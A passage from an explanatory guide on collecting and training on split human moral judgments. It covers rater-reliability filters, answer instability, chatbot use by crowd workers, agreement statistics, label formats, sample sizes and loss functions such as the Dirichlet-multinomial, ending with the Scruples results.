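where [*a* = *t*] is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it isn't, and ζ(*a*) is how often the rater picks *a* when spamming. MACE doesn't know the right answers. It infers them from the raters' answers, giving more weight to raters who seem competent, and estimates each rater's competence θ at the same time. In practice, a rater who often disagrees with the others gets a low score.

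Suppose ten people judge ten items. Eight of them agree on every item, calling three actions wrong and seven not wrong. Ruth reads every item carefully and believes that people owe strangers a polite hearing. She agrees with the eight on six items but calls the other four wrong because they involve brushing somebody off. Tom clicks "not wrong" on all ten items without reading them.

MACE treats the eight raters' answers as correct. Ruth said "wrong" on all three items where the eight did, and on four of the seven where they didn't. The best-fitting values for her are θ = 3/7 and a ζ that always picks "wrong". So according to MACE, Ruth knows the answer 43 percent of the time and otherwise clicks "wrong" regardless of the item. Tom's best-fitting θ is 0. If the builder removes the two lowest scorers, this rightly excludes Tom, but it also excludes Ruth, and the four brush-off items go from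 nine votes to one to unanimous.

A plain agreement score does even worse here. Ruth would be dropped first, because she matches the eight on only six items, while Tom matches them on seven.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested MACE and similar filters on real data. Of the 22 datasets they considered, only two had kept the spammers' answers and had enough ratings per item. One had 123 people judging the safety of chatbot conversations, 19 of them spammers. The other was a survey of 207 MTurk workers, 40 of them spammers. The filters often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers, and on the MTurk survey no filter was more accurate at identifying spammers than removing nobody. Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat one answer, like Tom, but many filters look for random answers.

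Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5 percent of raters this way. Since 15 to 19 percent of raters in these datasets were spammers, most spammers would remain. A builder needs other evidence to catch them, such as failed attention checks or implausibly fast answers, neither of which would flag Ruth.

Another approach is to change the score. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a model that lets different groups of raters have different right answers. In simulations where groups disagreed systematically, its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. This helps when the builder knows which groups disagree, but it wouldn't help Ruth if she were the only person in her group who cared about politeness.

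### People who change their answer

Boerstler and colleagues repeated six of their kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They randomized the order of the patients and their features to make repeated questions harder to recognize. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyze. These people departed from their own usual answer at most 1 percent of the time on three easy questions and 12 to 14 percent of the time on three controversial ones. The researchers put the rate for controversial questions across both studies at around 10 to 18 percent. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to a repeated question.

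Haste doesn't seem to explain this. People took longer when they departed from their usual choice, and they changed their answers more often when the two patients were close to equal by their own standards. A pop-up asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 percent of the time.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed up with a bigger sample. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed every attention check, and 404 of those completed at least three sessions. These participants changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time, again more often on questions with more tradeoffs. Models trained to predict the least stable participants' answers had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher than models trained to predict the most stable participants' answers.

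Some of these changes could be improvements. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two participants in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone don't show whether someone reconsidered or was just tired. A builder who wants to know has to ask people why they changed their answers.

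If answers vary independently from one session to the next, the figures from Boerstler's larger study imply that about one person in five would give different answers to a controversial question asked twice, compared with about one in a hundred for an easy question. Easy items are therefore the ones to repeat when checking for careless raters. Repeating hard items is still useful because it shows how much of the disagreement among raters comes from people who are undecided.

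### Answers written by AI

A rater can also paste the item into a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, were among the first to measure this. They paid MTurk workers to summarize medical abstracts, trained a classifier to recognize ChatGPT's summaries, and checked its results against logged keystrokes. They estimated that workers had used AI for 33 to 46 percent of the summaries. But there were only 46 summaries, and the researchers had picked a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. Raters may use chatbots less often when they only have to click "wrong" or "not wrong", which is much less work.

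Later measurements vary enormously:

| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts* | People with at least one AI-assisted written answer, summer 2025 | Under 10% on Prolific, over 80% on MTurk |
| Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* | Prolific submissions with help from ChatGPT, December 2022 to February 2026 | 1% |
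| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Respondents that appeared to be fully automated | 11–16% on MTurk, 1% or less elsewhere |

The study by Sehgal and colleagues is the most informative because it matched workers' ChatGPT histories with records of their submissions instead of guessing from writing style. It covered 712,930 submissions and 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT weekly and had agreed to share their histories. Although 68 percent of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, 21 people accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions. The data didn't cover other chatbots, which many of the workers also used, so the true rate of AI use could be higher.

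Raters also use AI to answer opinion and multiple-choice questions. Among the AI-assisted submissions, 55 percent involved AI content for a subjective answer, such as an attitude or an evaluation, and 53 percent involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers. Approval ratings don't help much in detecting AI use, since researchers approved 99.6 percent of the assisted submissions, including all 60 in which the instructions had clearly banned AI.

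The automated respondents on MTurk looked more like old-fashioned bots than chatbots. According to Retraction Watch, the political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify these results, because Prolific hasn't given them access to its detection tool.

The damage depends on what share of answers come from a chatbot. Suppose 70 percent of people would clear the man who closed the door, and a chatbot always clears him. If 1 percent of answers come from the chatbot, the measured share clearing him is 70.3 percent, which hardly matters. At 10 percent it is 73 percent, and at 80 percent it is 94 percent, which hides most of a real disagreement. Reliability scores could make this worse. Leading chat models matched the majority label on most of Machidon and colleagues' items, so a rater who copies a chatbot's answers may well score higher than Ruth.

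Researchers haven't settled on how to handle crowd workers' use of AI. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 had noticed AI use. Most of the 44 identified it by an AI-like writing style or suspiciously fast completion. Over half excluded the answers, about a quarter labeled and kept them, and six kept them with no special treatment.

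Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and pasting, and telling people plainly whether they may use AI. They found no AI use among 50 Prolific workers whom they had asked to avoid it, although AI use on Prolific was already low. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk lowered the quality of the answers. For a moral dataset, I'd also ask raters to explain a few of their judgments in writing, since a click leaves no text to examine.

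### Pay, consent and distress

Workers who earn a fixed amount per task earn more per hour by rushing, so the builder should base pay on how long the task took in the pilot. Pay shouldn't depend on agreeing with other raters, because that would give people a reason to report what they think the majority believes instead of their own judgment.

The same goes for withholding pay on suspicion of AI use. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 39 percent of the researchers who noticed AI use rejected submissions, although the signs they relied on are often unreliable. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, whether or not they suspected AI. Their consent form also told people that the survey would record what they typed, where they clicked and their IP addresses. People who know this may use AI less than usual, which is good for the dataset but could lead such studies to underestimate how common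 AI use is elsewhere.

Disturbing items can affect which raters stay. In a 2023 report for *Time*, Billy Perrigo described Kenyan workers who labeled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, took home less than $2 an hour, and said the work had scarred them. If the raters most upset by such material quit, those who remain will tend to mind it less, and their labels will understate how bad other people think it is. Warnings, the option to skip an item, and a record of who dropped out all help.

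Moral judgments can also reveal a person's religion or politics, so each rater's record needs protection even without a name. Sometimes it is safest not to collect a detail at all. For D3CODE, Davani and colleagues set no quotas for non-binary raters, because disclosing that identity is unsafe in many countries, and they didn't ask about sexual orientation. As a result, D3CODE can't show whether gay and straight raters disagreed about the comments that mention gay people.

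## Finding out why raters disagree and recording the split

Three of the ten imaginary raters said it was wrong to close the door on the salesman. Suppose one of them clicked "wrong" by mistake. Another pictured a nervous teenager, and would have answered "not wrong" if the item had described the salesman as a pushy man on his third visit. The third, Ruth, thinks the salesman deserved a polite hearing. One of the seven who answered "not wrong" was torn and might well say "wrong" tomorrow.

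The builder should treat these four people differently, even though the label counts are 7 and 3 whatever their reasons. The misclick is worth correcting, and the item needs another sentence about the salesman. The torn rater's answer is only weak evidence of that person's view, while Ruth's is the kind of answer a survey of moral opinion is meant to collect.

### Telling the causes apart

Each cause has a test that would reveal it.

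| Cause | Test | Sign that this is the cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Collect reasons, and show them to the rater again later | The rater rejects their own answer | Correct or remove that answer |
| Unclear or incomplete item | Add the missing fact, in different versions for different raters | People who read the same version agree | Rewrite the item |
| Unstable answer | Ask the same question again | The same person changes sides | Keep both answers |
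| Difference in values | Compare raters with different moral views | The same people dissent on related items, for similar reasons | Keep the split |

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) drew up a similar list in *Data Annotation as Measurement* after reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten researchers who had worked on labeling projects. They distinguish vague instructions from items with missing facts, because better instructions can't supply a fact that the story leaves out. They also add an easily overlooked cause, answers from the wrong kind of respondent, such as a chatbot in a survey of human opinion.

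When values cause the split, Harvey and colleagues suggest improving the instructions or refining the answer categories. That suits the hotel chain, but not a model builder who wants people's own views. According to the labeling guide for *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), a collection of Chinese social media posts, training raters to disagree less only hides how subjective moral values are.

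Mistaking the cause of disagreement can also hurt workers. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which managers treated all low-agreement answers as errors and refused to pay large numbers of workers. Disagreement on that scale more likely comes from an unclear task, which would also confuse new workers.

To test for a missing fact, the builder can give some raters a version with a teenage salesman and others a version with the pushy man. If each group mostly agrees, the original item was two questions in one. The builder needs both versions because adding a single detail can raise agreement just by making the case easier. For example, if the new version says that the salesman had already refused to leave twice, almost everyone will clear the narrator.

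*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) gives an idea of how much such details matter. Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, and each person saw only one version of each dilemma. Replacing a stranger with someone close, such as a family member, raised the share of people who would break the rule by 12 percentage points on average. Vivid descriptions of suffering raised it by about 10 points, and spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule by 8. Shifts of this size could reverse a 55 to 45 split but wouldn't usually explain an 80 to 20 one.

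Four of the people interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* said they needed more information to decide a hard case, and that this information might change their first judgment.

Asking raters the same question again separates people who are undecided from people who disagree with one another. On one of the controversial kidney questions in Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, 53 percent of the answers favored one patient and 47 percent the other. If everyone had answered at random, each person's more common answer would have made up about 60 percent of their responses over 10 to 20 repetitions. The actual figure was 86 percent, so most of the split came from people with fairly settled, opposing views, although some came from wavering.

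Repeating questions takes little extra work, but few researchers do it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 language-processing papers reported whether raters agreed with themselves. One of their interviewees had apparently never heard of the idea. People also change their answers in different ways. Keswani and colleagues found that some came to consider fewer facts about the patients over time, while others seemed to change at random.

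Differences in values are the hardest cause of disagreement to establish. Comparing men with women or young with old may not reveal them. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of how people judge the "canceling" of public figures, found no significant relationship between raters' demographic traits and their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. The researchers instead grouped raters by their questionnaire answers, and the groups differed most on purity and authority, values that could plausibly divide people over a moral item.

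A builder who tries enough groupings of raters will find some difference by chance, so it is best to choose the groups before looking at the answers. It also helps to check whether a group that disagrees on one item also disagrees on related ones. If the people who object to closing the door also object to ignoring a friend's call, and give similar reasons, a difference in values is a better explanation than repeated misclicks.

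How often each cause occurs depends on the task. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, Sandri and colleagues (2023) sorted disagreements about offensive language into sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found subjectivity the most common. The same may well be true of moral dilemmas, but a builder has to check, because badly written items could cause just as much disagreement.

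### Asking raters to judge their own reasons

The most developed method for finding mistakes comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) set out to separate errors from legitimate differences in interpretation. They had four people label 500 items on which earlier raters had disagreed. The raters could choose more than one label but had to write a sentence explaining each choice, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

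At least a month later, the same four people saw all the label-explanation pairs for each item, without names. They made 7,732 judgments about whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who chose it still accepted their own explanation.

Four raters judged whether the statement that newspaper inserts can cost as much as $5 follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. The passage says that the price of an insert "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece." Two raters chose "neither" because the passage gives no maximum price, and all four later accepted this explanation. One rater had written that the statement follows from the passage, but all four rejected that, including the rater who wrote it. Another had chosen "contradicts" because the passage says 5 or 6 cents, not $5.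 That rater later rejected this explanation, although two of the others found it sensible. The researchers count the "contradicts" answer as an error because the rater who gave it no longer stands by it.

Overall, raters still accepted 88.6 percent of their own pairs. Dropping the pairs they rejected raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement. Keeping only the pairs that most of the other raters accepted raised it to 0.69, but part of that increase is automatic because removing unpopular answers is bound to raise agreement. Mistakes explained some of the disagreement, but much of it remained. After raters withdrew their own mistakes, the average item had 1.5 different labels, down from about 1.8.

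The same procedure could work for moral items, though Weber-Genzel and colleagues didn't test this. Raters would give a verdict and a one-sentence reason, then judge everyone's reasons a month later. The rater who misclicked might have written "He was quick and polite about it" next to "wrong", and would probably notice the mismatch. Ruth would reread her reason and still accept it. The other raters could agree that her reason supports "wrong" without agreeing that the narrator did anything wrong.

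Moral items add a risk that raters will mark a reason as senseless because they don't share the value behind it. The builder should therefore count an answer as an error only if the rater who gave it rejects it on a second look. This test is imperfect because raters see other people's explanations next to their own, so a rater who rejects their earlier answer may have been careless at first or may have since read a better argument. The builder could ask a follow-up question to find out which it was.

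The method also takes a lot of rater time. Each rater spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly five minutes per item. A builder with thousands of items could run the second round on a random sample to estimate how many dissenting answers are mistakes.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Most builders summarize disagreement in a single number. The simplest is raw agreement, the percentage of items on which two raters give the same answer. It can be misleading because raters sometimes agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

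κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*),

where *A* is the raw agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer.

Suppose two raters agree on 68 percent of items, and each says "wrong" half the time. By chance, both would say "wrong" on 25 percent of items and "not wrong" on another 25 percent, so *C* is 0.5 and kappa is 0.18/0.5 = 0.36. If they still agree on 68 percent of items but each says "not wrong" 80 percent of the time, *C* is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and kappa is 0, meaning they agree no more often than if they had labeled items at random at those rates.

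Real moral datasets can be even more lopsided. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) uses a collection of 35,108 tweets that 23 trained raters labeled for moral content. Only 14 percent of the labels marked a tweet as having to do with authority, so two people labeling at random at that rate would agree about 75 percent of the time. Each rater labeled only about a seventh of the tweets on average, so the researchers report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle missing answers. When three or more raters label every item, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which estimates chance agreement from all their answers combined.

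The three raters in *Moral Safety in LLMs* judged 100 items adapted from DailyDilemmas, a 2025 collection of everyday dilemmas. In one item, a teacher sees a colleague who is also a friend bullying students, and must choose whether to report it or stay silent. The raters chose an action before reading the likely consequences and again afterward. They also answered two other questions about one person in each story, such as the friend in this one.

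| Question | Raw agreement between pairs | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which action to take, from the dilemma alone | 65–68% | 0.32 |
| Which action to take, after reading the consequences | 66–69% | 0.36 |
| Whether the description of the person is good, bad or neutral | 83–89% | 0.71 |
| Which action is best for the person | 94–98% | 0.92 |

Silence is plainly better for the friend, so raters can agree on that much more easily than on what the teacher should do.

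Reading the consequences raised kappa by only 0.04 on 100 items, which could easily be chance. This suggests that missing information about consequences wasn't the main reason for the disagreement. But the raters had already answered once, and some may have kept their answers to be consistent. Showing the consequences to new raters would be a fairer test. Nobody asked the raters to decide again without new information, so the kappas also don't measure how much of the split came from people who were undecided.

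A low kappa would be normal even if every rater were careful, certain and fully informed. If a set of dilemmas each divide the public 80 to 20, and each answer is the majority view equally often, two people picked at random will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time, so kappa will be 0.36. If the dilemmas divide people 70 to 30, kappa falls to 0.16. A builder whose dataset records these opinions perfectly could raise kappa only by changing the items or the raters, or by pressing people to agree.

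Expertise doesn't guarantee a high kappa either. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reports low to moderate agreement on argument quality, even among the experts who devised the categories.

Conversely, a high kappa can hide a problem, because everyone may misread a misleading item in the same way. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees knew that agreement doesn't prove correctness, but felt they had to report high agreement for others to accept their data. There is no settled threshold for "good" agreement, and one review found 22 published ways to measure it, many of them mathematically equivalent. A builder should report raw agreement and how often raters used each answer alongside kappa, so readers can see what produced the number.

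### One true answer or one for each rater

Some builders not only measure disagreement but also use a statistical model to resolve it. The statisticians Alexander Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic model in 1979. It assumes that each item has one true answer, which nobody observes, and that each rater has a fixed tendency to make certain errors. For example, a strict rater might recognize every wrong action but condemn half of the acceptable ones.

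The calculation starts with a guess at the true answers, usually based on the votes. It then estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their answers with that guess. Next, it uses the error rates to improve the guess, giving more weight to answers from raters who seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing. For a possible true answer *t*, the improved guess is

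P(*t* | all answers) ∝ P(*t*) × P(*a*₁ | *t*) × P(*a*₂ | *t*) × …,

where P(*t*) is how common *t* is across all items and P(*a*₁ | *t*) is how often rater 1 gives the answer they gave when the truth is *t*.

Unlike MACE, which gave Ruth a low competence score, this model allows different error rates for different true answers. It can represent Ruth as strict, but it still counts her strictness as error. From her answers in the earlier example, it would estimate that she condemns 57 percent of innocent actions, and would therefore give her objections less weight.

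Assuming one true answer also changes what the output means. Suppose each of the ten raters on the salesman item is right 80 percent of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each vote for "not wrong" multiplies the odds of that answer by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each vote for "wrong" divides them by 4. With seven votes against three, the odds are 4⁴ = 256 to 1, which gives a 99.6 percent probability that the narrator did nothing wrong. The soft label for the same votes is 0.7, the share of raters who voted "not wrong." An ethics model trained on the 99.6 percent figure will learn that hardly anyone could object, although three of the ten raters did.

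Dawid and Skene's model suits questions of fact, such as whether the narrator let the salesman finish a sentence, and guidelines that everyone must apply the same way. It suits questions of moral opinion only if the builder is prepared to argue that they have right answers and that raters tend to find them.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to drop the assumption. They write the answer that rater *i* considers right for item *j* as

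μ*ᵢⱼ* = μ*ⱼ* + δ*ᵢⱼ*,

where μ*ⱼ* is the interpretation that people share and δ*ᵢⱼ* is this rater's lasting departure from it. The answer the rater actually gives also depends on how ambiguous the item is, on the rater's general habits, such as strictness, and on passing conditions, such as tiredness. With one answer per rater per item, nobody can tell a lasting departure from a passing lapse, so this approach needs repeated questions or something like VariErr's second round.

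Chew and colleagues applied their model to the VariErr data. When they counted departures from the consensus as errors, the odds of an error were nine times as high on ambiguous items. This result is partly circular, because they used the raters' answers to decide which items were ambiguous. When they instead used the raters' own second judgments to identify errors, the odds of an error were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Raters tended to stand by their answers on the items where a consensus rule would most often overrule them.

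The researchers also estimated what determined whether a judge accepted a label and its explanation. Acceptance varied slightly more between judges than between items, and some pairs of people consistently accepted or rejected each other's reasoning. Chew and colleagues conclude that these data fit individual truths better than a single shared truth. The evidence is fairly thin, since there were only four judges, and a judge who accepts fewer explanations may just be harder to please. The researchers also point out that two people can keep agreeing because they use the same shortcut or had the same training.

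### What each kind of record keeps

The builder has to decide how much of the split to save, ideally before collecting any answers.

| Record | What it keeps of the salesman item | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "Not wrong" | The three dissenting answers |
| Discarding items below 80% agreement | Nothing | The whole item |
| Label counts | 7 and 3 | Who dissented |
| Soft label | 0.7 and 0.3 | Who dissented and how many people answered |
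| Per-rater record | Each rater's answer | Reasons and repeated answers, unless the builder adds them |

Many projects label items by majority vote but discard some of those that raters disagree on. For *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (2023), three crowd workers judged whether a machine-written context affected the morality of an action as intended. The researchers used the majority's answer for the training data, but kept test items only if all three workers agreed. The workers all agreed on the moral question 57 percent of the time, so this filter would remove more than two in five items. A high score on such a test doesn't show how a model handles the cases that people disagree on.

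A less drastic option is to store the divisive items separately. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* separates the situations on which all raters agreed from those on which they split. Raters split on roughly half of the 2,200 situations, and in 230 of those, each of the three possible answers got at least one vote. A builder who wants only clear cases can use the first set, while the second remains available for studying disagreement.

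Soft labels are enough for some purposes. For *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 versions of each of six actions, including stealing and euthanasia, and asked 101 people to blame, support or stay neutral. They grouped the versions by the shares of people who gave each answer. Majority labels wouldn't have allowed this, since an action that 59 percent of people support would look the same as one that 95 percent support.

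A soft label records the share of raters who chose each answer, but not how many raters there were. In one of Morlat and colleagues' scenarios, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn at night. The shares of the three answers are 0.588, 0.235 and 0.176. The smallest group that could produce these numbers is 17 people, divided 10, 4 and 3, but a group of 34 or 1,700 could produce them too. Publishing the number of raters next to the shares solves this problem without collecting more data.

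Investigating the causes of a split afterwards requires a record of how each rater answered. Suppose ten people judge ten items, and every item splits 7 to 3. These counts could arise if the same three people dissented every time, which would suggest a lasting difference in values or habits. The same counts could also arise if each person dissented on three items, which would look more like slips, wavering or items that people read differently.

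A per-rater record is much less useful if raters rarely judge the same items. In the tweet collection behind *Learning Moral Diversity*, a few people did most of the labeling, so many pairs of raters may have few items in common. To avoid this, a builder can give all raters a small shared set of items and divide the rest among them.

### How many raters a split needs

Even a perfect record of five answers contains only five answers. Suppose 60 percent of the public would clear the narrator and 40 percent wouldn't. If five people answer, the chance that at least three of them hold the minority view is

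10(0.4³)(0.6²) + 5(0.4⁴)(0.6) + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32.

The label most raters choose will be the minority's view about 32 percent of the time. With 25 raters this happens about 15 percent of the time, and with 101 raters about 2 percent.

Small samples also make people look more united than they are. If the public is evenly divided, the average consensus level among five raters is 0.69, because one side always has at least three of the five votes. With ten raters it is 0.62. Builders comparing consensus levels across datasets should therefore check that the datasets used similar numbers of raters.

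The same uncertainty affects the shares. If seven of ten raters clear the narrator, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of the public that would do so runs from about 40 to 89 percent. (This is the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the usual textbook formula.) The salesman item could therefore be nearly uncontroversial, or most people could side with Ruth. If 70 of 100 raters clear him, the interval is about 60 to 78 percent, which is enough to tell which side has the majority. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many raters, and estimating a 70 percent share to within 5 points takes roughly 320 raters.

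These figures assume that the raters are a random sample of the public, and adding raters won't correct skewed recruitment.

Few builders can afford hundreds of raters for every item. With a budget of 10,000 answers, a builder could cover 1,000 items with ten answers each or 100 items with 100 answers each. Ten answers per item may be enough for training, because a model can learn from patterns across many items and random errors in the individual splits partly cancel out. For testing whether a model predicts the right split on a particular item, 100 answers are much better. A sensible compromise is to spend most of the budget on many training items with few raters each, and the rest on a small test set with many raters per item.

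### What to release

A good starting point for a public dataset is the format of Learning With Disagreements, a series of competitions for models that predict how people's answers vary. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, which put four datasets into the same format. Each item lists the individual answers under anonymous rater identifiers, along with the soft label calculated from them. In one example, four people rated how sarcastic it is to answer "hi!" with "hi", on a scale from 1 to 6. Their ratings of 1, 3, 1 and 2 give a soft label of 0.5 for 1 and 0.25 each for 2 and 3.

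A moral dataset needs a few more fields so that other people can run the tests for mistakes, missing facts, instability and values.

| Part of the release | Fields |
|---|---|
| Items | Identifier, full text, exact question and answer options, language, version, source, training or test set |
| Answers | Item and rater identifiers, answer, reason, "unclear" flag, date and session, position in the session, time taken |
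| Summaries | Number of raters, label counts, soft label, majority label |
| Raters | How the builder recruited them, relevant background, answers to any questionnaire about moral values |
| Documentation | Instructions, screenshots, pay, rules for excluding items and raters |

The answers should include those the builder excluded, with the reason for each. Otherwise nobody can check whether the filters removed careless raters or people like Ruth. Each repeated answer should have its own dated entry so that it doesn't overwrite the earlier one.

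Raters' backgrounds need the most care. Leonardelli and colleagues distributed them in a separate file, and Park and colleagues made their demographic questions optional. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual dataset about hate speech and morality, includes unusually detailed information about raters, such as their politics, religion, income and sexual orientation. These details could help researchers explain disagreements, but Persian, Italian and English each had only one rater. Anyone who knows who labeled the Persian texts could look up that person's answers, so an anonymous identifier offers little protection. When a group is that small, the builder can publish the judgments and withhold the personal details, or share those details only with researchers who agree to keep them confidential.

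## Training a model on split judgments

The salesman item now has ten answers, seven of them "not wrong". Ordinary training requires a target output, and the builder's choice of target determines whether the model learns anything about the three people who objected.

### What the loss rewards

The penalty that training reduces is called the loss, and the usual one, for majority and soft labels alike, is cross-entropy. These are the losses for two possible predictions on the salesman item:

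| Probability of "not wrong" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

With the majority label, the loss depends only on the probability of "not wrong", so the confident model's 0.99 gives a loss close to zero. The soft label also gives "wrong" a weight of 0.3, and the model assigned it a probability of only 0.01. The penalty for that low probability accounts for almost all of the 1.39 loss.

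Because seven raters gave one answer and three gave the other, the lowest possible soft-label loss on this item is 0.61, so even a model that predicts the split exactly will have a loss well above zero.

Majority labels push a model toward certainty. Because a model rarely memorizes every item, it still learns some of the dissent when similar items get different majority labels, but it underestimates how much there is. Suppose there are thousands of similar stories, 70 percent of the public would clear the narrator in each, and five raters judge each one. "Not wrong" will get the most votes in about 84 percent of the stories, so a model trained on the majority labels will give "not wrong" a probability near 0.84. With 25 raters per story, that probability will be near 0.98. Adding raters makes the majority label more reliable but moves the model further from the real split.

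This matters a lot for a model that should reflect what people think, but not for the hotel chain, which wants one answer.

### The Scruples experiment

In 2020, Lourie and colleagues compared several training targets on moral judgments. Their dataset, *Scruples*, contains 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum, with 626,714 judgments, from November 2018 to April 2019. Readers of the forum comment with an abbreviation for one of five verdicts. In one held-out portion of the data, 54 percent of judgments blamed the other person, 30 percent the anecdote's author, 9 percent nobody and 5 percent everybody, while 2 percent asked for more information.

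The researchers wrote search patterns to pull these verdicts out of the comments. They counted only direct replies to the story, which are more likely to be independent judgments than replies to other commenters. When a comment contained several verdicts, they kept the first unless a word such as "but" suggested a change of mind. Posters sometimes edit their stories in response to the comments, so the researchers used the original text, which a forum bot had saved.

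They also checked 625 comments by hand. The patterns caught 94 percent of the verdicts against the other person but only 78 percent of the requests for more information, so the dataset somewhat understates how often readers felt they lacked facts. The median story has eight judgments, but a few stories have thousands.

A second part of the dataset has 10,000 random pairs of actions taken from the story titles. Five crowd workers chose the less ethical action in each pair. In one pair, all five judged telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library to be less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The workers first had to pass a screening based on MACE, the reliability score that would have excluded Ruth, so they may have disagreed less than unscreened workers would have.

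Lourie and colleagues trained models on four kinds of target: the majority label, the soft label, and two that use the label counts. In the first of the count-based targets, each judgment is a separate training example, so a story with 800 judgments has 100 times the influence of a story with eight. The second uses the counts with a different loss.

### A divided public or an unsure model

A single probability doesn't distinguish a predicted split among people from uncertainty about which answer they will all give. A Dirichlet-multinomial loss trains the model to represent the two separately.

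An ordinary model computes a raw score *z*ₖ for each answer *k*, takes exp(*z*ₖ), and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. The Dirichlet-multinomial version skips the division and uses αₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) as the parameters of a distribution over possible splits. The predicted share for an answer is still αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the parameters, but a larger α₀ now also means a more confident prediction of the split.

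The loss follows in three steps. Let *p*ₖ be the unknown share of people who would give answer *k*. The Dirichlet distribution makes each possible set of shares likely in proportion to

∏ₖ *p*ₖ^(αₖ − 1).

If the shares were known, the chance that *N* raters produce the counts *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on would be

*N*! / (*y*₁! *y*₂! …) × ∏ₖ *p*ₖ^*y*ₖ.

Since the shares are unknown, the last step multiplies the two expressions and averages over every possible set of shares. The exponents add, so the average has the same form as the Dirichlet's own scaling constant, with αₖ + *y*ₖ in place of αₖ. This gives

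P(*y* | α) = [Γ(α₀) Γ(*N* + 1) / Γ(*N* + α₀)] × ∏ₖ [Γ(*y*ₖ + αₖ) / (Γ(αₖ) Γ(*y*ₖ + 1))],

where Γ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole, with Γ(*n* + 1) = *n*!. The loss is −log of this probability. The formula matches the one in Stan's *Multivariate Discrete Distributions*, a reference page for a statistical programming language.

The formula in *Scruples* has Γ(*N*) and Γ(*y*ₖ) where it should have Γ(*N* + 1) and Γ(*y*ₖ + 1). Γ(0) is undefined, so the formula fails whenever nobody chose one of the answers. The faulty terms don't depend on α, so a builder can leave them out during training.

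Compare a model that outputs (6, 4) for "not wrong" and "wrong" with one that outputs (0.6, 0.4):

| Parameters | Predicted share for "not wrong" | Chance that ten raters split 7 to 3 | Chance that all ten agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | 0.6 | 17% | 4% |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | 7% | 38% |

Both models predict a share of 0.6, so the soft-label loss doesn't distinguish between them. But the first predicts a divided group, while the second assigns a substantial probability to a unanimous verdict either way. The first model therefore has the lower loss if the ten raters split 7 to 3, and the second has the lower loss if all ten clear the narrator. Neither model is very certain about the exact split. A very certain model would output something like (60, 40).

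This only works with several raters per item. With one rater, the formula reduces to αₖ/α₀, so the parameters (6, 4) and (0.6, 0.4) get the same loss whichever answer the rater gives.

### What the different targets achieved

The following scores are for RoBERTa, a strong language model at the time. Lower cross-entropy means a better prediction of the split. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model's top answer matches the majority label, giving rare verdicts the same weight as common ones.

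| Training target | Stories: cross-entropy | Stories: F1 | Action pairs: cross-entropy | Action pairs: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1.043 | 0.278 | 0.578 | 0.757 |
| Soft label | 1.027 | 0.346 | 0.570 | 0.764 |
| Label counts | 1.045 | 0.239 | 0.570 | 0.763 |
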